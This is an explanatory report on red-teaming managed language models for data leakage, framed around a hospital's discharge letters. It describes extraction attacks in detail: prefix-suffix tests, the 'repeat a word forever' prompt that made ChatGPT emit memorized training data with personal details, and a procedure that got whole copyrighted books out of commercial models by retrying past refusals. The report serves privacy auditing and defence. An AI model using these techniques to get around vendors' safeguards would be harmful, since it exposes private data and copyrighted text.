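# Red-Teaming for Data Leakage in Fully Managed Language Models

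## What the customer can see and what can leak

A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Many organisations use a fully managed model, or managed model, which a vendor trains, hosts and updates, and which the customer reaches through an app or a programming interface. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its faults before somebody else does. For a language model, this mostly involves adversarial prompts, which try to draw out behaviour that the vendor meant to prevent. Red-teaming for data leakage looks for text that comes out of the system and should have stayed in it. A customer who red-teams a managed model works from outside and has little evidence beyond prompts and replies.

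### Who controls what

A hospital that rents a managed model to draft discharge letters might want to know whether patient data could leak. The hospital decides which staff may use the model and what they may paste into it. If it builds its own application, it also writes the system prompt, the instructions that the software places before each user's message, which users usually do not see. The vendor may add its own system prompt, which the hospital does not see.

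The vendor controls nearly everything else. It chose the training data, and it holds the weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the replies. OpenAI's product page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a knowledge cutoff of 30 April 2026 for that model. From this, customers can learn how recent the training data is, but little about what it contains.

Vendors also run filters, software outside the model that blocks or alters text. *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, Anthropic's guide for developers, describes safety classifiers that can decline a request. The hospital's software then receives a refusal code with a category and can pass the request to a different model. A tester who does not record which model answered may end up mixing results from two models.

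Customers have some control over whether the vendor keeps logs. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 requires 30-day data retention unless Anthropic expressly agrees to waive it. A hospital whose policy forbids the vendor to keep patient text therefore needs that agreement or another model. Since 26 October, Google has stored requests by default for new paid projects on one of the two main Gemini interfaces, and a customer who doesn't want this has to switch it off (Google, 2026).

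The vendor also decides when the model changes. Google retired Gemini 3.7 Flash on 8 October 2026 and now routes requests that name it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. If the hospital tested the old model in September and never changed its code afterward, it has been running an untested model since October. OpenAI offers snapshots, which fix a version so that its behaviour stays the same, but for GPT-6 Astra it lists only the undated model name.

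### Three things called leakage

"Could patient data leak?" is really three questions, because people use the word leakage for three different events.

Training text can reappear in a model's replies because the weights can store particular passages in recoverable form, which is called memorization. Patient text can get into the weights if it was on the public web when the vendor collected its data, if the vendor trains on what customers send, or if the hospital has a model trained on its own letters.

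A model can reveal its hidden instructions, or system prompt. The weights hardly matter for this kind of leak, because the prompt is part of the model's input each time it answers. *LeakAgent* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes one tool that tests for leaks of both system prompts and training data. In its formal set-up, a targeted system prompt is part of the model's current input, whereas targeted training data need not appear in the input at all. A leaked system prompt would reveal the hospital's working rules, but it would reveal patient data only if someone had carelessly included some in the prompt.

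What customers send to the service can also reach the wrong people, through logs, stored files, caches or a fault that mixes up two customers' sessions. Many of these routes never pass through the model's replies, so prompting the model is a poor way to look for them. (Researchers also say leakage when benchmark answers turn up in training data, which is a different matter and spoils test scores without exposing anybody's secrets.)

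Suppose a nurse pastes a discharge letter into the system on Monday. On Tuesday a tester prompts the model about that patient and gets nothing from the letter. The weights in use on Tuesday almost certainly date from before Monday, so they could not have contained the letter and the test could not have found it there. The letter may still be in the vendor's logs. If the vendor trains on customer data, the letter may also end up in the weights of a model released next spring, which Tuesday's test cannot check.

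### Extraction, membership inference and differential privacy

Testers who look for training text try either to make the model print it or to determine whether it was in the training data.

*Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) defines extraction as occurring when some input makes the interface return a text from a protected set, which the defender specifies beforehand. In the exact version, only a verbatim copy counts, while the approximate version also counts texts within a chosen distance of the original. A targeted test gives the model the opening of a known passage and accepts only its original continuation, while an untargeted test accepts any protected string of a given length. The hospital can write out a protected set for its own letters but not for the vendor's training data, so it has no reference texts for checking most of what a managed model might leak.

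Membership inference means telling whether a text was in the training data. Researchers usually set it up as a game in which a coin toss decides whether a certain text goes into the training data. The tester, who knows the text and can study the finished model, then has to say whether it was included. Liu and colleagues score a tester by the advantage (p₁ − p₀)/(1 − p₀), where p₁ is the tester's success rate and p₀ is the success rate from guessing, which is one half in this game. A tester who is right 60% of the time has an advantage of 0.2.

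Differential privacy is a guarantee about how a model was trained, and it limits how much any one record can change the result. A training procedure M satisfies it with parameters ε and δ if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in a single record, and for every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The same bound holds for anything people later do with the model, including reading its replies. If a model trained without a certain patient's record would print a particular sentence with probability 1%, adding the record can raise that to about 1.1% at most when ε = 0.1 and δ = 0. With ε = 8, the multiplier is nearly 3,000, which puts the bound far above 100%, so it rules nothing out. A vendor's claim that a model is "differentially private" therefore means little unless the vendor also gives ε and δ.

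The customer also has to ask what counts as a record. Liu and colleagues note that for language models, it is often a text fragment. If one patient's history is spread over forty fragments, then at ε = 0.1 the multiplier for the patient is e⁴, or about 55, compared with about 1.1 for a single fragment.

Liu and colleagues argue that membership inference and differential privacy are poor stand-ins for extraction risk, though many people use them that way. Both concern the difference that a record makes, whereas extraction risk is how likely the text is to come out, whatever the reason. The researchers compared the probability of short fragments of emails from the energy company Enron under GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and under a copy of GPT-2 that had further training. Some fragments were likely to come out of the copy even though the extra training had raised their probability only a little.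 Others had become far more probable but were still unlikely to appear. Liu and colleagues therefore propose a separate measure, the number of queries an extraction would need.

Their objection is strongest for text that a model would produce anyway, such as stock phrases or a famous book. It is weaker for a rare diagnosis that appears in only one patient's record. A model trained without that record would almost never print the diagnosis, so by the inequality above, a small ε and a tiny δ keep the probability small for a model trained with it. The hospital could take some comfort from such a guarantee if the vendor gave one for the right unit.

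### The access ladder

What a tester can find out depends on what the interface accepts and returns. Access ranges roughly from text only, through control of sampling settings, log-probabilities, and fine-tuning, to weights and then training data.

With text-only access, the tester sees only the words the model produced on that occasion. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) use the term "black-box access" for querying a system without seeing its inner workings, and they argue that auditors need at least this much access and in some cases more.

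Sampling settings control how much chance affects the output. At each step the model assigns every token a score, and software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token. Temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities. If three candidates have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 changes them to about 78%, 20% and 2%. Top-k keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to p. With k = 1 the software always takes the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. This matters to leak testers because the standard extraction test, as Liu and colleagues describe it, counts a passage as extractable if greedy decoding completes it from its opening.

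Log-probabilities are the model's scores for possible next tokens, and some interfaces return them for the top few. With them, a tester needs far fewer repeated queries. If the next word of a patient's letter has a probability of 2%, a tester who sees only text will see that word in about one of every fifty replies. Log-probabilities show the 2% after one query, as long as the word is among the candidates the interface reports. Cen and Alur classify access to log-probabilities as gray-box access.

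Some vendors sell fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, through their interface. The customer gets a copy of the model and knows part of its training data, so they can run controlled experiments. Fine-tuning also creates a new risk. A hospital that fine-tunes on discharge letters has itself put patient text into the weights, and anyone allowed to prompt the copy might get some of it out.

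A tester who has the weights can compute the probability of any passage without a filter interfering or an update changing the model mid-test. Access to the training data helps further, because the tester can search it to check whether the model copied a suspicious sentence or made it up. Vendors don't always grant these levels of access in the same order, and one may well sell fine-tuning while withholding log-probabilities.

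### Where commercial interfaces stand

Liu and colleagues surveyed commercial interfaces and found that, in April 2026, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-4 returned probabilities for the top 20 tokens, while Microsoft's Azure version of the OpenAI interface returned them for the top 5. All three let customers control sampling. Anthropic's Claude accepted sampling settings but returned no probabilities, and GPT-5 offered neither probabilities nor sampling settings. Vendors have since withdrawn much of this access.

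OpenAI shuts down GPT-5 on 11 December 2026 and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, according to its list of retirements. Their successors are more closed. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* instructs developers to remove temperature, top-p and log-probabilities from any request that uses reasoning, the working-out that a model does before it answers. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol cannot run without reasoning, so they return only text, without log-probabilities. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can, and the restriction doesn't apply to them when the customer turns reasoning off.

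The survey's entry for Claude now describes some older models. Anthropic told developers that a non-default sampling setting produces an error on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and can produce one on Claude Haiku 5.5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still accepts such settings. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, resells Claude, and its *Claude Fable 5.1* gives the rules for a stronger model. Customers can't set top-k at all, and the only values they can enter are 1.0 for temperature and 0.99 for top-p.

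Google deprecated all three sampling settings in July 2026. On one model, according to Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, the service ignores custom values and answers anyway. A tester who requests greedy decoding there gets ordinary random sampling without warning and may mislabel the result. Claude's error messages are inconvenient, but they alert the tester to the problem. Google still partly supports log-probabilities. The request format in Google's *Generate content with the Gemini API* still had fields for them in June 2026, but the newer Interactions interface has none. When a developer asked why in LossFunctionary's forum thread, *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, the reply was that the omission is intentional.

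Anthropic also rejects requests to Claude Fable 5.1 in which the customer writes the first words of the reply, and Google requires developers to stop doing this on its recent Flash and Flash-Lite models. These restrictions remove a simple method for testers, who could previously begin the reply with the opening of a passage and have the model continue it.

OpenAI is cutting back on fine-tuning and does not support it on GPT-6 Astra. It closed self-service fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026, and active customers can start new jobs only until 6 January 2027. According to Tessl (2026), a software company's blog, Google and Anthropic still offer managed fine-tuning to enterprise customers through cloud platforms.

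A managed model is one whose weights and training data stay with the vendor. A hospital that rents GPT-6 Astra therefore has the lowest level of access, and it cannot repeat published tests on that model if they need log-probabilities or greedy decoding. The table shows where in the system each of the three kinds of leak arises.

| Part of the system | Training text in replies | Disclosure of hidden instructions | Exposure of what customers send |
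|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of the vendor's model | Memorized passages can surface for any customer | Only if the instructions were in the training data | Only if the vendor trained on customers' requests |
| Customer's fine-tuned copy | The customer's own examples can surface for anyone with access to the copy | Only if the examples contained the instructions | The vendor also holds the training file |
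| Input to the current request | Does not arise here | The main source: the system prompt is part of the input | Pasted or attached records can surface in the reply |
| Prompt cache (stored computation from earlier prompts) | Does not arise here | Faster replies may confirm a guess at how a prompt begins | The same, if customers share a cache |
| Logs and stored requests | Only later, if the vendor trains on them | Anyone who can read the logs may see the system prompt | The main source: theft, staff access or a fault between accounts |

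## Prompting a model to reproduce its training text

A tester without access to a model's weights can still prompt the model with text that should lead into a memorized passage and check whether the model outputs that passage.

### The prefix and suffix test

Suppose the hospital has kept a leaflet about knee surgery on its public website since 2015, so the vendor may have collected it. A tester splits a 100-token passage from the leaflet into a 50-token prefix and a 50-token suffix. The tester sends the prefix to the model, lets it write 50 tokens and compares them with the suffix. If they match, the passage counts as extracted. The tester repeats this for every passage in the leaflet and reports the share extracted.

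*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the most common procedure, both in research and in the reports that vendors publish with new models. It also notes that the procedure works badly on chatbots, which tend to answer a fragment of text instead of continuing it.

Results depend heavily on the details. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, break any extraction test into five parts: the model, the way software picks each token, the rule for choosing prompts, the score, and the rule that turns a score into a verdict. Their basic score is the probability that the model writes the suffix y₁, y₂, …, yₙ after the prompt p, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

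Pr(suffix | p) = Pr(y₁ | p) · Pr(y₂ | p, y₁) · … · Pr(yₙ | p, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

If each token of a 50-token suffix has a probability of 99%, random sampling produces the whole suffix in about 61% of attempts, compared with about 0.5% if each token has a probability of 90%. Greedy decoding would produce the suffix every time in both cases, because the right token is always the most likely one. A tester who must use random sampling, as customers of GPT-6 Astra do, could easily miss the passage in the 90% case.

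A longer prefix often extracts more text. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), a study of models whose weights anyone can download, explains that extra context can raise the probability of the text that follows. This helps only if the model has memorized the passage, so a tester cannot extract an arbitrary text just by lengthening the prefix.

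The suffix has to be long enough to rule out coincidence. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) gives the usual minimum as 50 tokens, or roughly 37 words. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) chose the same figure in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* after checking news articles for overlap with a large training dataset that predated them. Apart from quotations, they found no accidental overlap longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that to be safe.

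A match on a shorter suffix is weaker evidence of memorization. Cooper and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, on Wikipedia passages. With suffixes of only 10 tokens, the model completed passages from outside its training data about a quarter as often as passages from inside it. Counting every 10-token match as memorization would therefore have produced many false positives.

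The prompt also must not contain the text the model is being tested on. A capable model will copy a paragraph from its prompt whether or not the paragraph was in its training data, so a successful copy is not evidence of memorization.

### Exact and near-exact matches

Suppose the leaflet tells patients to "keep the wound dry for five days and call the ward if it becomes hot or swollen", and the model reproduces this but writes "ring" instead of "call". (A real test would use a longer passage.) Exact matching would not count this as a reproduction, even though 16 of the 17 words are right and in the right order. If the sentence contained a patient's details, the one changed word would make no difference to that patient.

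*PrivacyGuard* (2025), which describes software for privacy audits, scores replies in three ways. The strictest rule requires the reply to equal the suffix. The second accepts any reply that contains the suffix, so a chatbot can write a sentence of its own first. The loosest finds the longest sequence of tokens that appears in both texts in the same order, even with other tokens in between, and accepts the reply if that sequence is long enough. The leaflet example would pass at a threshold of 90%. On emails from Enron, the loosest rule gave higher extraction rates than the second.

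The choice of matching rule can change the measured memorization rate by more than a factor of ten. In its *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google tested its own open-weight models with 50-token prefixes and suffixes and found approximate memorization roughly 24 times as common as exact memorization. Exact matching can miss most of the training text a model reproduces. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) likewise states that many attempts to extract copyrighted works produce near-exact copies but are counted as failures.

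Looser matching is safe only when the matches are long. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reported that some fine-tuned models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. Cooper, who works on rival measures, objects that this figure comes from adding up matches as short as five words. For 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, the study reported 20–51% coverage even though no reply matched more than 20 consecutive words of its excerpt. Cooper accepts the study's longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, as genuine extraction. The objection to the 85–90% figure seems right, because a fluent writer who knows a novel's plot will produce many of its five-word phrases by chance.

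### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

The leaflet test is targeted. In an untargeted test, the model writes freely. This suits an attacker who does not know what is in the training data, but someone then has to work out which of the model's sentences are copied from it.

According to Nasr and colleagues, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues prompted GPT-2 in 2021 with short strings from the internet and looked up its output on Google by hand. They confirmed about 600 memorized examples, or about 0.00001% of the training data. Nasr and colleagues later used a similar prompting method but replaced the manual lookup with an automatic search of nine terabytes of web text. In one billion tokens of GPT-2's output, they found 165,628 distinct 50-token strings that also appeared in the web text. The two counts use different units, but the gap is so large that manual checking must have missed most of the leakage.

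They also compared the targeted prefix test with untargeted free generation on GPT-Neo 6B, whose training data is public. Free generation produced only 1,799 (about 36%) of the 5,010 passages that the prefix test had extracted, even after several hundred billion tokens. It also produced 618 that the prefix test had missed. A tester who knows the text therefore has a clear advantage, but neither method finds everything.

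At first, ChatGPT seemed much less likely to leak training text. The researchers sent random snippets to GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and asked it to continue them. Only 0.02% of the tokens in its replies were part of 50-token passages that matched known web text, compared with about 0.85% for a related model without the chat training.

The researchers then asked the chat model to repeat a single word forever. After a few hundred repetitions, it often began producing unrelated text, some of which came straight from its training data. This prompt made the model emit training text about 150 times as often as in normal use. For $200, the researchers collected more than 10,000 different memorized examples, the longest over 4,000 characters. They checked 15,000 of the replies for personal information and found memorized names, addresses, phone numbers or similar details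 in 16.9%.

The researchers now had a list of passages that a commercial model had certainly memorized, which outsiders rarely have. They ran the ordinary prefix test on the 1,000 longest. The chat model completed 3.5% exactly and another 4% almost exactly, while the sister model without chat training completed 75%. Chat training had evidently made the passages harder to extract without removing them. A customer who relied on the prefix test would have missed over 90% of these memorized passages.

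Nasr and colleagues reported the repetition method to OpenAI in August 2023 and found no other commercial model on which it worked. According to *Bye Bye Bye* (Breitenbach and Wood, 2024), OpenAI was filtering such prompts by November 2023, and it closed a remaining gap, which also affected GPT-4, after two Dropbox engineers reported it in January 2024. ChatGPT also began to flag the request as a breach of its terms, according to 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’*.

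Researchers still only partly understand why it worked. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) traces the drift to an early layer that treats a long run of one token as the beginning of a text. It does not explain how this leads the model to output training data. In a follow-up, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (2025), Nasr, Rando and colleagues recovered thousands of training examples with two methods that undo a model's chat training.

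### Whole books from four commercial models

Between mid-August and mid-September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tested whether customers could still extract long copyrighted texts from four commercial models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3. They tried eleven books under US copyright and two in the public domain there, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. Like most customers, they worked without log-probabilities.

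Their procedure had two phases. In the first, they split the opening sentence or two of a book, gave the model the first part and asked it to continue the text exactly. They moved to the second phase only if the longest run of words that the reply shared with the held-back part covered at least 60% of that part. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 continued the text directly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, and the researchers overcame this with many varied attempts.

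In the second phase, they repeatedly asked the model to continue until it refused, it reached the end of the book, or they had made a fixed number of requests. They supplied only the book's opening, so the rest had to come from the model.

To score the result, the researchers compared the whole output with the book. They calculated near-verbatim recall, the share of the book's words that came out in long, almost exact passages and in the right order:

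near-verbatim recall = m / |B|,

where |B| is the number of words in the book and m is the number of matching words in the passages that survive two rounds of joining and sorting. The first round joins runs of matching words if no more than two words separate them, and then discards anything shorter than 20 words. The second round allows gaps of up to ten words and discards anything shorter than 100. The gaps must also be of similar length in both texts.

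Suppose a story has 1,000 words and the output matches it in four places. The first two matching runs, of 60 and 45 words, are separated by one changed word. A run of 30 words follows after eight more changed words, and a run of 90 words appears much later. The first round joins the 60 and the 45 into a passage of 105 words. The second round adds the 30, which makes 135, and discards the 90-word run because it is isolated and shorter than 100 words. So m is 135 and the recall is 13.5%. The discarded run is more than twice as long as the usual minimum for claiming extraction, so the score is strict and tends to understate what the model reproduced.

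*Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the first book in the series, gave these results:

| Model | First reply to the opening | Near-verbatim recall | Longest near-exact passage | Cost of the second phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Refusal | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Continued the text | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | Continued the text | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
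| GPT-4.1 | Refusal | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also produced nearly all of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. Most other experiments yielded 10% or less of the book. Results varied widely between books even for the same model. Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced three quarters of the first Harry Potter book but no countable passage from the fourth in the main run.

A low percentage can still mean a lot of text. The 4.0% from GPT-4.1 is about 3,200 words, and Grok 3's 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* is about 3,700.

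Ahmed and colleagues say the table should not be read as a ranking of the models by safety, because they tuned the settings separately for each model and mostly reported the single run that extracted the most. GPT-4.1, which looks safest in the table, stopped because it refused to continue after the first chapter, so its result does not show how much it had memorized. When the researchers started afresh at each chapter and retried after refusals, they extracted more of the book. In early trials, they also extracted four chapters of *The Great Gatsby* from ChatGPT's web app, though they could not reliably do the same through the programming interface. A hospital whose staff use the app should therefore not rely only on tests of the programming interface.

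As a check, the researchers included a novel published on 31 July 2025, after the training cutoffs of all four models. As expected, every model failed the first phase on it. Every model also failed on *The Duchess War*, a 2012 romance in Books3, a collection of pirated books used to train language models. Failure therefore does not show that a book was absent from a model's training data.

The researchers notified the four vendors on 9 September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. By late November, Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat app. When the waiting period ended on 9 December, the procedure still worked on some of the systems, but the researchers did not say which ones.

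### Newer models and the vendors' own tests

Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of the models that vendors sell in late 2026. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* appeared in March 2026 but used the older models GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1. Repeating the book study exactly would now be difficult because Ahmed and colleagues set the temperature to 0 for every model, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 do not allow that setting. The extraction figures for 2025 models show that commercial safeguards could fail, but they are not a precise measure of how well today's safeguards work.

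Vendors can run larger tests because they have the training data. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes Google's prefix and suffix test on more than 700,000 training documents. Google found that its Gemini 2 models, including version 2.5, memorized long text at a much lower rate than their predecessors, and it found no personal information in the outputs classified as memorized.

Gemini 2.5 Pro is also the model from which Ahmed and colleagues extracted three quarters of a Harry Potter book for $2.44. This is compatible with Google's result, because Google averaged over a broad sample, in which one famous novel hardly counts, whereas Ahmed and colleagues chose texts that were likely to be extractable. The owner of a particular document can infer little from a low average, since that document may be one of the exceptions.

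### Famous books and rare records

Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that an earlier study had found to be highly memorized by Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. This was a sensible way to test whether extraction is possible at all, but it makes their recall figures a poor guide to ordinary text.

Famous books are easy targets mainly because the training data contains them many times. The more often a text appears in training, the easier it is to extract, which *FictionalQA* (2025) calls the most widely confirmed result in this field. Larger models need fewer repetitions. Near-duplicates also contribute to memorization. *Merlin* (2026), a paper on removing duplicates, cites an estimate that each contributes about 80% as much as an exact duplicate.

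Accounts differ on how steeply memorization rises with the number of copies. *Merlin* cites a log-linear relationship, in which every tenfold increase in copies adds about the same amount of memorization. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey, cites a steeper one, in which doubling the copies more than doubles memorization. The two accounts draw on different experiments, and the curve probably depends on what one measures. The survey adds that models seldom memorize text with few copies, and this finding matters most for the hospital.

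Retraining experiments suggest that famous text is easier to extract at least partly because it is repeated in the training data, not only because of some other trait such as a simple style. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes researchers who removed repeated sequences from the training data, retrained the models and found much lower privacy risks. According to the survey, models trained on the original data produced ten times as much memorized text as models trained on data without exact and near duplicates.

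Removing duplicates works less well when developers do it crudely. Nasr and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia, a family of open models, one trained on data without duplicate documents. At 6.9 billion parameters, about 0.55% of the ordinary model's output was memorized text, against 0.60% for the version with duplicates removed. They attribute the lack of improvement to the coarse method, which left many repeated passages in place. A vendor's statement that it removes duplicates is therefore more informative if the vendor also says whether it compares whole documents or short passages.

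Unlike Harry Potter, a patient's discharge letter may appear in the training data only once, if at all. Researchers call a text k-eidetic if the model has memorized it and it appears in at most k training documents. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) explains that low values of k are more worrying, since a name and phone number from a single document are more likely to be private than a common phrase. The study uses a set of 100-token passages that each appear exactly once in The Pile, a public training dataset. Nobody outside the vendor can assemble such a set for a managed model, because counting copies requires the training data.

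If the hospital gets a chapter of Harry Potter out of its managed model, it learns that memorized text can pass through the interface and its filters, but not how likely a single letter is to come out. A failed attempt would reveal just as little about the letter, because the vendor may specifically block well-known books.

Some private text, however, appears many times in the training data. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) found that the memorized sequences in two collections of real messages, the Enron emails and the chatbot conversations in WildChat, were often heavily duplicated. Emails quote earlier emails, and hospital staff copy paragraphs from one letter into the next. A patient with a long illness might have the same history in forty letters, so counting each patient once would understate the risk to that history.

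The published results may also understate the risk to rare text. Nasr and colleagues searched for ChatGPT's output in nine terabytes of web text, which was more likely to include passages with many copies in the training data. The model could therefore have reproduced a passage from one obscure page without the search finding it. When they checked 494 outputs by hand with Google, they found 150 on the web, while the automatic search had found only 70. Neither method could have confirmed text that was never public, such as a private letter.

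## Telling real training data from invented text

A tester who sends a model the opening of a known leaflet can compare the reply with the rest of the leaflet, but often there is no known text to compare it with. Suppose the hospital's tester asks the managed model for a sample discharge letter, and the reply contains a full name, a phone number and something shaped like a password. These details might belong to a real patient or to nobody, and only the vendor could search the training data for them. *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2026) lists this lack of correct labels among the obstacles to testing closed models, and notes that apparent recall can also come from hallucination, meaning plausible but false output, or from general reasoning.

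### Four explanations for a phone number

When a model outputs a nine-digit number, it may have memorized the number from a training document or invented it. A model trained on millions of letters can produce nine plausible digits as easily as a plausible sentence.

The model may also have inferred the details from general patterns. If a prompt mentions Dr Anna Berg and shows that her colleagues' email addresses all have the form first.last@hospital, the model can work out her address even if no training document contains it. Correct inferences can harm people too. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) cites work in which models predicted traits such as location and income from Reddit posts with up to 85% accuracy. Deleting one person's record from the training data would not prevent such inferences.

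Finally, software around the model may have fetched the number from a web search, an attached file or an earlier conversation and added it to the input. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) uses "memory" to mean pieces of a user's earlier input that a system extracts and adds to later queries. This is separate from memorization in the model's weights.

Inference accounts for more apparent leaks than one might expect. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, tested models with public training data in 32 languages. They gave each model the 100 tokens that precede a real email address or phone number and checked whether the right one followed. They also measured how much of the answer the prompt gave away:

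c = L / |s|,

where |s| is the length of the answer and L is the longest run of characters that it shares with the prompt. If the prompt contains the fax number 555 0142 and the answer is 555 0143, six of the seven digits match and c is about 0.86.

The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, completed 118 phone numbers correctly. On average, those prompts already contained 85% of the number, compared with 18% when the model failed. The success rate for email addresses was close to zero when the prompt contained less than half of the address. Given only a person's name or similar details, the model produced the right phone number in less than 0.01% of attempts.

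These models are small and old by current standards, so the results do not show that a managed model has memorized as little. *Hubble* (2025), however, tested models trained on personal details that the researchers had inserted themselves. Even models trained on paraphrased biographies could answer new kinds of questions about the people described. A model can therefore reveal a memorized fact in wording that matches no training document.

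### Matching against public text

The first check is to search the web for the suspicious text. If a long, unusual string appears on a public page, the model probably did not invent it. But the match does not show whether the string came from the training data or from a search tool that fetched the page during the conversation. The page's date helps a little, because a page that first appeared after the model's knowledge cutoff is unlikely to be the training source and may contain text copied from a chatbot.

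A word-for-word match can also arise without memorization. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) describes models that still completed some passages exactly after researchers had removed those passages from the training data. These passages include a list of American presidents with their terms of office and a run of December dates, which a model can continue from general knowledge. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment on another model and found that many of the passages it completed were software licences and other boilerplate. A long match is weak evidence of memorization when the text is this predictable.

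Finding no match proves little, since a search can miss public pages and cannot find a private letter at all.

### Length and unpredictability

How often invented strings match real ones by chance depends on how many strings are possible. If a tester compares N invented strings with R real ones, and all S possible strings are equally likely, the expected number of chance matches is N · R / S. If 40 million of a country's 100 million possible mobile numbers are in use, about 400 of 1,000 invented numbers will reach a real person. Secret keys made of 32 random letters and digits have more than 10⁵⁷ possible values, so comparing 1,000 invented keys with 10 million real ones gives fewer than 10⁻⁴⁷ expected matches. Chance is therefore a plausible explanation for a working phone number but not for a matching key.

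The calculation assumes that a model invents strings at random, but models strongly prefer some strings to others. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, use the example "The murder was committed by", which a model may well complete with "John Doe". The full sentence might be in the training data. But "John Doe" is a common placeholder name, so the model could produce it without having stored that sentence. Bayes' rule separates the two possibilities:

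P(s | p) = P(s) · P(p | s) / P(p),

where p is the prompt and s is the continuation. P(s) is large if the continuation is common everywhere. The fraction P(p | s) / P(p) is large if it goes with this prompt in particular.

Their metric counts a passage as memorized only if P(s | p) is high enough to matter and the ratio P(s | p) / P(s) is high. To estimate P(s), they average the probability of the continuation after 5,000 openings sampled from the training data. If "John Doe" has a probability of 20% after the murder sentence and 1% on average, the ratio is 20. If a patient's rare name has a probability of 20% after the opening of her letter and one in ten million on average, the ratio is two million.

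Tiwari and colleagues applied the metric to two families of open models. In the largest model, 55–90% of the passages that the usual definition counts as memorized failed the stricter test. So did around 40% of a sample of passages that each occur only once in the training data. The ratio is an imperfect separator because context alone can raise it. For example, it rises for "John Doe" because a name is more likely in a sentence about a murder than in one about soup. Setting the threshold with phrases that are easy to predict, as the researchers did, reduces this problem but doesn't guarantee any particular false-positive rate.

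The metric needs log-probabilities and samples of the training data, so a customer cannot run it on GPT-6 Astra. Counting replies cannot replace the log-probabilities, because 100 replies are enough to estimate a probability of 20% but not a probability of one in ten million. The researchers also have not validated the metric on models with chat training. A tester with text-only access can still use the same idea by asking the same question about several made-up patients. If the same phone number comes back for all of them, it is not tied to the real patient's name.

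### Surprisal probes

Ravichander, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models*, developed a test that needs only text from the model under examination. It relies on surprisal, a measure of how unexpected a word is in its context:

I(w) = −log₂ P(w | context).

The researchers hide an improbable word, such as one with a probability of one in 1,000 (a surprisal of about 10 bits), and ask the model to fill the gap. If the context does not give the word away and the model still gets it right, memorization is the most likely explanation. In one passage, the speaker tells someone they are so far from the speaker's inner circle that they are basically a "hexagon", a word few people would guess.

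The researchers used probabilities from BERT, a small open model, to find surprising words, so they needed no log-probabilities from the target. They chose a small model because small models memorize less. They counted a passage as memorized if the target recovered at least two hidden words, so that one lucky guess would not decide the result.

The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old models, on extracts from popular books and from books published after the models' training cutoffs. About 82% of the extracts that the probes flagged for GPT-4 came from the popular books, compared with 57% for a prefix test and 50% for guessing. The probes found between 62% and 75% of the popular extracts, depending on how the researchers chose the words. The probes were less accurate on newspaper articles, where at best 65% of those flagged were ones that GPT-4 had allegedly memorized. Discarding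 words that other models could guess raised this to 70%, but lowered the share of these articles that the probes found from 44% to 14%.

A controlled experiment shows why discarding guessable words matters. GPT-3.5 filled 17% of the gaps in a set of science questions it had probably never seen, and 90% after the researchers fine-tuned it on those questions. Dropping the guessable words cut the first figure to 7% and the second only to 85%. A larger model can evidently guess some words that surprise BERT, and today's models can probably guess still more.

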